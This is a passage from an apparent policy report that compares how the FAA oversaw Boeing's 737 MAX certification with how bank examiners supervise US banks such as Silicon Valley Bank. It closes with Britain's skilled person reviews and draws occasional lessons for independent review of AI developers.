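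Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it would owe a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discounts could have totaled almost $400 million. According to notes from the 2013 meeting, calling MCAS new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyer replied in 2020 that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that, according to the notes, the name was for internal use only.

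The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA, assembled its own timeline. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes to MCAS. The Columbian's account of the timeline describes another document that the FAA never saw, in which Boeing's engineers classed the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable, because they thought it extremely unlikely. Boeing considered the analysis internal, so the FAA didn't have to review it.

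These records point to three separate failures. Unit members worked under pressure from the company, teams didn't pass important information to each other, and the FAA had delegated more work than it could check. Fixing one of these would not necessarily have fixed the others.

### Pressure on the people acting for the FAA

The FAA knew about the pressure before it certified the MAX. It had investigated cases in which Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company instead. In a 2015 settlement, it made Boeing agree that the two most senior people in its ODA "will not advocate" for the company.

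In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. The survey measured perceptions across the unit, so it can't establish how often pressure changed a decision or whether it affected MCAS. But if nearly three in ten reviewers fear the consequences of complaining, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they aren't under pressure.

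An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. He thought this check was gone.

In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 unit members. Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35 per cent of them, or about 11 people, raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. The sample was small, and the FAA planned an anonymous survey of the whole unit. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports employees as saying that the pressure was not necessarily overt and could come from fellow engineers trying to stay on schedule. Boeing said that it took the matter "with the utmost seriousness", supported the wider survey and had reminded managers to respect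 the unit's independence.

The June 2016 episode seems to have been of this quieter kind. The unit member raised concerns, and Boeing made minor adjustments to MCAS. But his colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted his concerns, and the company's review found "No real requirement violation". Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he didn't think so. Safety teams at AI developers can dismiss their own doubts in the same way, without anyone threatening them, and they usually lack even a unit member's legal duty to act independently.

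The FAA has also alleged more direct interference. In 2020 it proposed a fine of $1.25 million, and Shepardson of Reuters noted that Boeing had recently created an organisation to centralise investigations of such claims. Boeing later settled two cases for $1.21 million. One involved the structure of the ODA and interference with its members, and the other involved an airworthiness inspection, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. These sums were small compared with the hundreds of millions Boeing stood to lose over simulator training.

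### Information that stayed with one team

Even unit members who felt no pressure had no general duty to report concerns to the FAA. Their job was to decide whether the company had shown that a design met a rule. In several of the cases in the table, unit members could have followed the rules exactly and still left the agency uninformed.

The ODA also reduced ordinary contact with the FAA. Individual engineers used to deal regularly with someone at the agency, but under the ODA, Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the unit members and the agency's specialists, partly because those specialists had been receiving too many inquiries. An international team of regulators reviewed the certification in 2019 at the FAA's request. It found that unit members could contact the agency directly only on technical questions about an accepted way of meeting a rule, which prevented the free exchange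 of concerns.

Communication also failed inside Boeing. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign, he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on the advice of engineers, none of whom he formally supervised.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign because they took part in tests it affected, but they didn't tell the agency's other offices. The FAA office that oversees Boeing had delegated the certification work on MCAS and learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. Courthouse News reports that certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they also learned of it only after the crash.

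Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, so it is too simple to say that Boeing hid the system from its regulator. But those staff lacked other facts that would have made the change alarming, such as the simulator result. Staff in the training office could have judged the effect on pilots, but they didn't know about the change. Full access to a company's information helps only if somebody connects the relevant facts. A unit member had complained in an internal email in February 2016 that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

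### Delegating more than the FAA could check

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself but later delegated these as well.

The international team counted 45 employees in the FAA's Boeing office in 2019, overseeing about 1,500 unit members, or one for every 33. The office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and they worked on five Boeing aircraft families, often doing certification work as well as oversight. A year later, the inspector general counted 42 employees in the office. A small office can supervise a large group if it concentrates on the riskiest work, but the inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA lacked the guidance and data to do this, and that its findings were often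 about minor matters such as paperwork errors.

A regulator also has difficulty focusing on risk when it relies on the company to identify that risk. The FAA was supposed to stay involved in novel and safety-critical systems, but neither it nor Boeing classified MCAS as safety-critical, and Boeing made MCAS look less novel by describing it as an addition to an existing system. If the regulator decides what to examine from the company's summary, an error in the summary can lead it to skip the check that would have caught the error.

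The DOT Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in its 2021 audit, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process but that the process had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA didn't ensure that its staff were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. Two remained open in June 2026, including one to improve the procedures and records of the office that had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

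Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months. This seems fair, though it's partly a defence of the people involved, many of whom did what the system required.

More staff would probably have helped, but only if their managers had listened to them. The committee describes FAA managers overruling the agency's own specialists and siding with Boeing over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One respondent to the survey compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter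 of the staff responded, and dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to do so.

### The 2020 reform act

In June 2020 two senators from opposite parties introduced a bill to stop manufacturers from unduly influencing certification, as Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX Report May Boost Effort to Reform U.S. Airplane Certification* (2020) reports. That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

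Several provisions address what went wrong with MCAS. A manufacturer must give the FAA safety-critical information, including how any system that moves the flight controls without the pilots' command might fail. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules would have covered both MCAS and the four-second assumption.

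Under the act, the FAA must approve new unit members, who previously needed little more than the company's selection. Members may speak directly to FAA staff, and the FAA can impose larger civil penalties on a manufacturer that puts undue pressure on them. The act also requires manufacturers to adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks.

Under the act, Boeing still chooses and pays its reviewers, but it no longer makes the final decision on who they are. Gates reports in *FAA says Boeing is appointing people lacking expertise to oversee airplane certification* that many senior unit members had taken early retirement during the pandemic, and that by November 2021 the FAA was objecting that some of their replacements lacked the necessary expertise.

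No law can guarantee that the FAA will test an assumption independently. In a December 2020 report, the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, which were conducted for the MAX's return to service after the crashes. The FAA responded that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. If the committee was right, Boeing had influenced the retesting of one of the assumptions that had proved most dangerous.

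### What an expert panel could learn and publish

The act also ordered an expert review of companies that hold an ODA for large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024. The law required it to include safety specialists from NASA and several FAA employees. One member managed the FAA's Boeing office, so the panel was not fully independent when it assessed the agency's oversight.

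The panel's members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. Each interview lasted at least an hour, and the interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of Boeing's board. Boeing chose two people to receive all the panel's requests. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

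Panel members had to sign non-disclosure agreements with both the FAA and Boeing. Boeing stamped the documents as proprietary. Under the agreements, members could not use assistants, so they had to do more of the work themselves and could examine less. The agreements also kept proprietary information out of the public report, which limits how much readers can check.

The panel's 27 findings are mostly critical. Many employees didn't understand Boeing's safety procedures, and some doubted that its main reporting system would keep them anonymous. The panel asked for measurements of whether Boeing's efforts to strengthen the ODA were working, but the company didn't provide any, and the panel couldn't tell what effect those efforts had.

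In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of the ODA away from its design engineers and business units, and a year later it created an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Retaliation was still possible through salary and furlough ranking, the order in which employees lose work during cutbacks. A unit member's company supervisor, who influenced pay and promotion, could also take part in the annual audit of the work done for the FAA. Some unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones.

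This kind of punishment is hard to prove because a company can have legitimate reasons for a small raise or a poor ranking. In April 2024, Boeing's engineering union alleged that managers had retaliated against two unit members who insisted in 2022 on re-evaluating earlier engineering work for the 777 and 787. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*. A union official replied that the union regularly fought such cases.

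The panel also heard that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members without consulting them. The public report doesn't identify the aircraft, systems or dates involved, which may be due to confidentiality or a wish to protect the people the panel interviewed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agreements involved trivial or dangerous disputes. The House committee had named individual systems and quoted the emails about them, but its requests followed two crashes and carried the authority of Congress.

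The panel and the House committee also disagree on how much unit members should tell the regulator. The committee wanted them to bring the FAA more of their concerns. The panel found that FAA staff were asking unit members about matters beyond their delegated functions, such as suppliers and quality oversight, and recommended that the agency stop pressing them for this. The limit is reasonable, because unit members can't easily do their jobs if colleagues see them as informers. But the cases involving MCAS suggest that a unit member should at least be free to volunteer a safety concern that falls outside a particular approval.

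In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA said it was tracking the completion of each one. Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

### Sharing the final inspection

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, part of the fuselage of a 737 MAX blew out in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the part in place. The failure was in production and Boeing's oversight, rather than in design. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) concluded that the FAA's processes were not effective either.

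By then the FAA had taken back some of the authority it had delegated for finished aircraft. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. FAA inspectors did the final checks and issued the certificates themselves.

In September 2025 the FAA began to return the authority, with Boeing's unit members and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and was confident the step was safe. It also wanted to free its inspectors to spend more time watching aircraft being built, when they can see faults that later work may cover up. In July 2026 Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates for both models.

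FAA inspectors and unit members can be usefully compared because they alternate weeks, inspecting aircraft from the same factories to the same standard. If unit members consistently found fewer defects, they would probably be missing some or letting them pass. Similar findings are evidence that the company's staff inspect about as strictly as the government's.

The comparison has limits even for production. Boeing knew which group was inspecting each week, so it could have prepared more carefully for the FAA's inspections or moved a troublesome aircraft to another week. Unit members also knew that the FAA could compare their results with its own, which gave them good reason to be strict during the trial. The comparison also could not reveal a defect that both groups missed.

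Similar findings establish very little about design approval. An inspector who issues an airworthiness certificate compares an aircraft with its approved design. That comparison could have exposed the broken sensor alert, which was part of the approved design but didn't work on most of the fleet. It couldn't have exposed the danger in MCAS, because the software matched Boeing's FAA-approved design. An inspector from either side could have checked MCAS on both of the aircraft that crashed and found no discrepancy.

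Design approval also does not regularly produce near-identical cases. Unit members may make a finding on a new system only once, and years can pass before anyone learns that it was wrong. To run a similar test, the FAA would have to select some of their findings at random and have its own engineers repeat the work from the original data. In 2019 its Boeing office had 24 engineers for all of the company's airliners, so it could have repeated very few of the findings.

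## How bank examiners see almost everything and publish little

Boeing's unit members could see nearly everything inside the company, but they depended on it for their pay. An American bank examiner has comparable access but works for the government, and the bank can't refuse the examiner entry. The public learns very little of what the examiner concludes. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is unusually well documented because its regulator later published much of the confidential file.

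### From the first request to a public order

Three federal agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most other state-chartered banks. State agencies also examine the banks they charter.

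By law, OCC examiners may look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and the other agencies have similar powers. A bank can show examiners its lawyers' confidential advice and still have the right to withhold it from opponents in court. The agencies must examine most banks at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Banks pay much of the cost through fees and insurance premiums, but they can't negotiate the price or withhold payment from an examiner they dislike.

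Examiners monitor the largest banks all year. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve describes how a regional Reserve Bank assigns a dedicated team to each large bank in its district. The team meets managers regularly and reads the internal reports they use to run the bank. It also examines single subjects in depth, such as whether the bank could find enough cash in a crisis. Some of these examinations cover several banks at once, so examiners can see which have fallen behind.

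Examiners then give the bank a CAMELS rating, which scores capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). They also give a composite score, which is a judgement rather than an average. A poor rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and prevent it from buying other banks. Holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets get a separate rating for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls.

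When examiners find a weakness, they have several ways to press the bank to correct it.

| Step | What the bank has to do | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation or advisory | Take note of a weakness | No |
| Matter requiring attention | Fix the problem within a reasonable time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Give the repair priority | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Carry out a list of repairs that its board has agreed to | No |
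| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | Comply, or face fines and other penalties | Normally |
| Fine, or removal of an executive | Pay, or dismiss the person | Normally |

The agencies must publish their final enforcement orders, though they can delay publication if it would seriously threaten the bank's safety. Most problems never lead to an order. This is often good, since a bank that fixes a problem after a private warning has done what the examiner wanted. But outsiders can't tell a bank that had no problems from one whose examiners haven't yet decided to act.

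### Who owns the findings, and why the bank may not reveal them

An examination report belongs to the agency, even the copy in the bank's files. The report, the rating and the letters about them are confidential supervisory information, and a bank generally needs the agency's permission to disclose them. The bank's own records are treated differently. According to Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), under a rule the OCC proposed in August 2026, a business plan would be confidential supervisory information when the OCC holds it but not when the bank that wrote it does.

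The ban on disclosure also covers good ratings. If banks could advertise a rating of 1 or 2, customers would soon suspect the ones that stayed silent, and secrecy would no longer protect banks with poor ratings. Letting AI developers publish favourable reviews and withhold the rest creates the same problem, except that readers may not know that a withheld review exists.

Regulators give two reasons for the secrecy. The first is that it encourages candour. The OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), a bulletin on its proposed rule, describes a candid exchange of information with banks as the basis of effective supervision. Banks must by law answer examiners' questions, but an examiner can't ask about a problem that nobody has mentioned. Managers will volunteer less if they expect what they say to become public. Examiners may also write more bluntly if they know their criticism won't move the bank's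 share price.

The other reason for confidentiality is the risk of a run. A bank promises depositors their money on demand but lends most of it out for years. If too many depositors withdraw at once, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, so even a sound bank can fail because people expect it to. Publishing a bad rating could therefore cause the failure examiners are trying to prevent. This argument is strong for banks but applies poorly to AI developers, because a critical report wouldn't normally destroy a developer within days, though it could drive away customers and investors.

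### What depositors can read instead

The agencies publish the detailed financial reports that banks file every quarter, so anyone can look up a bank's loans, losses, capital and uninsured deposits. Banks with listed shares publish further accounts for investors. The agencies also publish one examination rating, for how well a bank serves poorer neighbourhoods under the Community Reinvestment Act. Congress may have been willing to make that rating public because it is unlikely to cause a bank run.

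The Federal Reserve also publishes the results of an annual stress test of the largest banks. It invents a severe recession, specifying unemployment, house prices and share prices, and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. The main result is how far each bank's capital ratio would fall. This ratio is the shareholders' money available to absorb losses divided by the bank's assets, weighted for risk.

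This fall helps to set a legal requirement. Suppose a bank's ratio drops from 12 to 8.8 per cent in the imaginary recession, a fall of 3.2 points, and a year of planned dividends equals another 0.4 points. The bank then needs a "stress capital buffer" of 3.6 per cent on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5 per cent. The buffer can't be lower than 2.5 per cent. For a large bank, an extra point means holding billions of dollars that it could otherwise pay to shareholders or lend against.

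### Whether the stress test itself should be secret

Bank regulators publish the manual for ordinary examinations but keep each bank's rating secret. For years, the Federal Reserve did nearly the reverse with stress tests. It published each bank's results and the hypothetical recession they were based on, but only part of the models used to calculate the results.

Its main reason was that banks could game the model if they knew the exact equations. They could buy assets on which the model underestimates losses, and so look safer without being safer. They might also all buy the same assets, so that an error in the model became a weakness in the whole banking system. AI evaluators keep test questions private for a similar reason.

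Banks objected that a regulator shouldn't impose a costly requirement using a method they couldn't examine or challenge. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, several business groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the secrecy broke the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. Hintze (2026) adds that the groups blamed the opaque models for volatile results. Their complaint has some force even for readers who want banks to hold more capital, because outside experts can't find mistakes in a model they haven't seen, and a mistake can make the requirement too low as well as too high.

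In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish almost everything about its stress-test models. According to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025), it would disclose each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, as well as the alternatives that staff had considered. It would also invite comments every year on the models and the hypothetical recession used in the tests.

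The Federal Reserve's board adopted the stress test changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a fuller account by 鲍 for the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Federal Reserve will take comments on major changes to its models before it makes them. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, and it expects the reforms to make capital requirements about half as volatile. Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks, and the worse result will count.

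Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Federal Reserve should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. That would weaken the legal case for publishing the models, because banks would have less to appeal against.

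An older case suggests that publishing a stress test may matter less than how hard the test then becomes to change. Before the 2008 crisis, a federal agency used a published stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the test had badly underestimated mortgage defaults, partly because the agency had never updated the model's parameters. The agency had written the model into a formal rule, which made changes slow. The Federal Reserve may avoid this problem because it has committed to annual revisions, but comments from banks that want lower requirements will slow those revisions somewhat.

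The 2026 test had unusually little at stake. The banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, and the Federal Reserve left their buffers unchanged while it worked on the reforms (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, for a total of about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's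 regulator closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve published its review seven weeks later. According to the *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote the review, with full access to the records and to their colleagues. The Federal Reserve also released a large set of examination letters that it would normally have kept secret.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open safety findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, examiners issued six findings about its liquidity, including problems with its plan for finding cash in an emergency and its assumptions about which deposits would stay. In May 2022, they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit, and required it to address all three immediately.

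Thirteen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems and data, while only one concerned interest rate risk, which did much to cause the bank's failure. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021 but raised them only as advisories or verbal observations, and didn't issue a formal finding until November 2022. They had seen the bank exceed its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017, so the delay wasn't due to a lack of access.

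The bank had also changed its models to make the risk look smaller. When it exceeded an interest rate limit in April 2022, managers changed an assumption about how long deposits would stay instead of reducing the risk. From July it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it had enough cash, and it switched to less conservative assumptions for that test too. Examiners accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action.

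The ratings changed more slowly than the findings. Examiners scored the bank's liquidity as strong until 2021, and they lowered its composite rating from 2 to 3 only in August 2022, its first downgrade since at least 2017. In late 2021, they had considered calling the holding company's governance deficient. But a previous team had rated the company satisfactory a few months earlier, and they decided they didn't yet have enough evidence to contradict that rating.

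### Why action was slow

The reviewers found several reasons for the delay but said they couldn't establish how much each mattered. A small team supervised the bank until it passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, and the team's scheduled hours for the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020. A new, larger team then needed time to learn about the bank. San Francisco examiners also usually sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing a rating, which encouraged everyone to keep collecting evidence.

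Congress also relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then raised the thresholds for stricter supervision. Examiners told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told Silicon Valley Bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers wouldn't support it.

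After the August 2022 downgrade, examiners planned another memorandum. In mid-February 2023, staff cited the bank to the Federal Reserve's board as an example of one with "significant safety and soundness risks". Examiners were still drafting the memorandum when the bank failed in March.

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, had asked for the review, and its criticism of the relaxed rules suited his views. The criticism may still be right, but the dated letters and ratings deserve more weight than the review's explanation of why examiners behaved as they did.

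### What secrecy hid from depositors

The bank's financial losses were public. Its annual report for 2022 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in the accounts, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion. A careful reader could have worked out that the bank would be in serious trouble if it had to sell the bonds.

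Depositors couldn't learn about the 31 findings, the failed cash tests or the downgrade, or that examiners had lost confidence in the people managing the risk. If the downgrade had become public in August 2022, some depositors would probably have left, and the bank might have failed sooner. Or it might have raised capital while investors were still willing to provide it. We can't tell from one failure which would have happened. Few customers acted on the published losses, so perhaps few would have read the findings.

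The secrecy also protected the Federal Reserve. A journalist or member of Congress who had known about the findings in 2021 could have asked why a bank with six new criticisms of its liquidity still had a top score for liquidity. Staff in Washington checked the San Francisco examiners' work, but in 2022 they rated San Francisco's large-bank supervision "Strong" and praised the team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank. The same staff took part in decisions about the banks, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

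The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who is more independent, published the *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that September. In 2026 the Federal Reserve commissioned another review. It argues in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that its staff had worked quickly and within a limited scope, and that it can judge the events more objectively now that time has passed. Starling, an outside firm that the Federal Reserve chose and hired, is leading the work, and some policy analysts doubt its independence. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked about the firm's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 relaxation of the rules. Several former Federal Reserve employees have refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Starling's founder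 says the firm is focusing on facts rather than politics.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Examiners can become deferential to a bank without taking any money from it. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the New York Fed's supervisors hadn't done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly from the New York Fed. The interviewees described a culture in which staff feared contradicting their superiors, weakened criticism by seeking consensus, and deferred to the banks. One interviewee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

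Examiners depended on the banks for much of the information they needed, so they wanted to keep relations friendly. METR has acknowledged a milder version of this in its work with AI developers. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire more people willing to ask awkward questions and protect those who did. The New York Fed didn't publish his report, which became public only through the official inquiry into the crisis.

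In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, and assigned her to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her conclusion. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014.

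In one recording, examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior colleague had called "legal but shady". They ask Goldman about it fairly gently, and afterwards one of them worries that too much criticism might discourage the bank from telling them about such things in future. This is the candour argument for secrecy, but here an examiner uses it to justify going easy on the bank.

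The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had fired Segarra for her performance, not for her findings about Goldman. A judge had already dismissed her lawsuit, partly because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was advisory rather than law. The recordings come from one examiner at one bank, and journalists chose the excerpts. But the recordings fit what Beim's interviewees had told him before Segarra arrived.

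### Two examiners, one bank

Stories about deference can't show how often examiners are too lenient, because few criticisms might just mean that a bank is well run. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, addresses this problem by comparing the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same banks. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examinations every 12 or 18 months. Both use the CAMELS scale, and neither the bank nor the regulator chooses whose turn it is, because the timetable is set in advance.

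Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often at the next visit. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital when federal examiners were in charge, so the difference affected banks' behavior as well as their ratings.

More banks failed in states where regulators were more lenient than their federal counterparts, which suggests that at least some of the leniency was a mistake, although a stricter rating isn't always more accurate. The economists found no evidence that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. State agencies seemed to give more weight to the local economy, where a tough decision could reduce lending, and some had fewer resources.

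This is better evidence than the FAA and Boeing could get by alternating their inspections of finished aircraft, because it covers judgements as well as physical defects and goes back years. However, it covers mostly smaller banks and provides no direct evidence about the teams assigned to the largest ones. The economists also needed access to confidential ratings, so an outsider couldn't have found the difference from published information.

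Banks can also exploit such differences by changing regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that office and made it harder for troubled banks to switch.

### Britain's skilled person reviews

British regulators have staff examiners too, but they can also use outside experts. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority order a review by a "skilled person", often an accounting or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the review covers. It may let the bank propose an expert, subject to its approval, or, since 2013, appoint one itself. In either case, the bank pays and must give the expert all reasonable help.

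The skilled person reports to the regulator. The bank usually sees a draft and can correct factual errors, but it can't keep an unwelcome conclusion from the regulator by ending the contract. A company's ordinary auditor is in a weaker position, because the company usually chooses it. A consulting firm acting as the skilled person still has reasons to please both sides, since it may hope for other work from the bank or its competitors and wants the regulator to approve it again.

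The arrangement suits a regulator that needs rare expertise for a few months, as governments dealing with AI often do. But the regulator has to know enough to ask the right questions and recognise a poor answer.

Skilled person reports are normally confidential. One exception was a report on how the Royal Bank of Scotland's restructuring unit had treated struggling small businesses. The Financial Conduct Authority commissioned it from the consulting firm Promontory in 2014 and received the final version in 2016. The reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment of customers, but not a deliberate effort to ruin healthy businesses for profit, which was the critics' most serious allegation. The regulator published only summaries, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee obtained the full report and published it in February 2018.

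### Changes to American supervision in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since narrowed what examiners may criticise. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve decided that a large holding company could count as "well managed" even if one of its three ratings was deficient. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one deficient rating in August 2022, so it would have qualified. The Federal Reserve also announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

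In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to focus on material financial risks and limited their reviews of past conduct, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The agencies want fewer warnings about processes and paperwork, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Another new rule could let nearly 200 more banks go 18 months between on-site examinations.

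The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports both sides. Its examiners wrote thirteen findings about computers and data and only one about interest rates, so a stronger focus on financial risk might have helped. But they also waited too long because they thought they needed more proof, and a higher bar for criticism could make that worse, since weak management is often visible before it causes a loss. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, urged the regulators to abandon the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

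Warren and other senators have also asked Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's current head of supervision, about reports that she may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*). If these allegations are true, examiners have reason to fear the banks they supervise, even though the banks don't employ them.

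The OCC and the FDIC proposed in 2026 to let banks share confidential supervisory information with affiliates, some contractors and possible merger partners without asking permission each time, according to Simpson Thacher. Under the proposals, the information could become public after 25 years. The FDIC would also let its chairman or senior staff approve other disclosures for good cause, after considering whether they might threaten financial stability.

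Examiners' files are a security risk too. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had accessed its email, which contained sensitive information about banks. In July 2026 the regulators promised to send and store less of the most sensitive material, read more of it at the bank, and tell banks about a breach within 72 hours, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026).

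### The five questions for bank reviews

| Question | US bank examination | British skilled person review |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer? | The agency assigns its own staff; banks contribute through fees and premiums | The regulator approves or appoints the expert, and the bank pays |
| What may the reviewer see? | Almost all records and staff, all year round at the largest banks | Whatever the bank holds that bears on the questions the regulator has set |
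| What does the public get? | Final enforcement orders and stress test results, but not ratings or most findings | Usually nothing, occasionally a summary |
| Who checks the reviewer? | The agency's managers, its inspector general and Congress, usually after a failure | The regulator that ordered the review |
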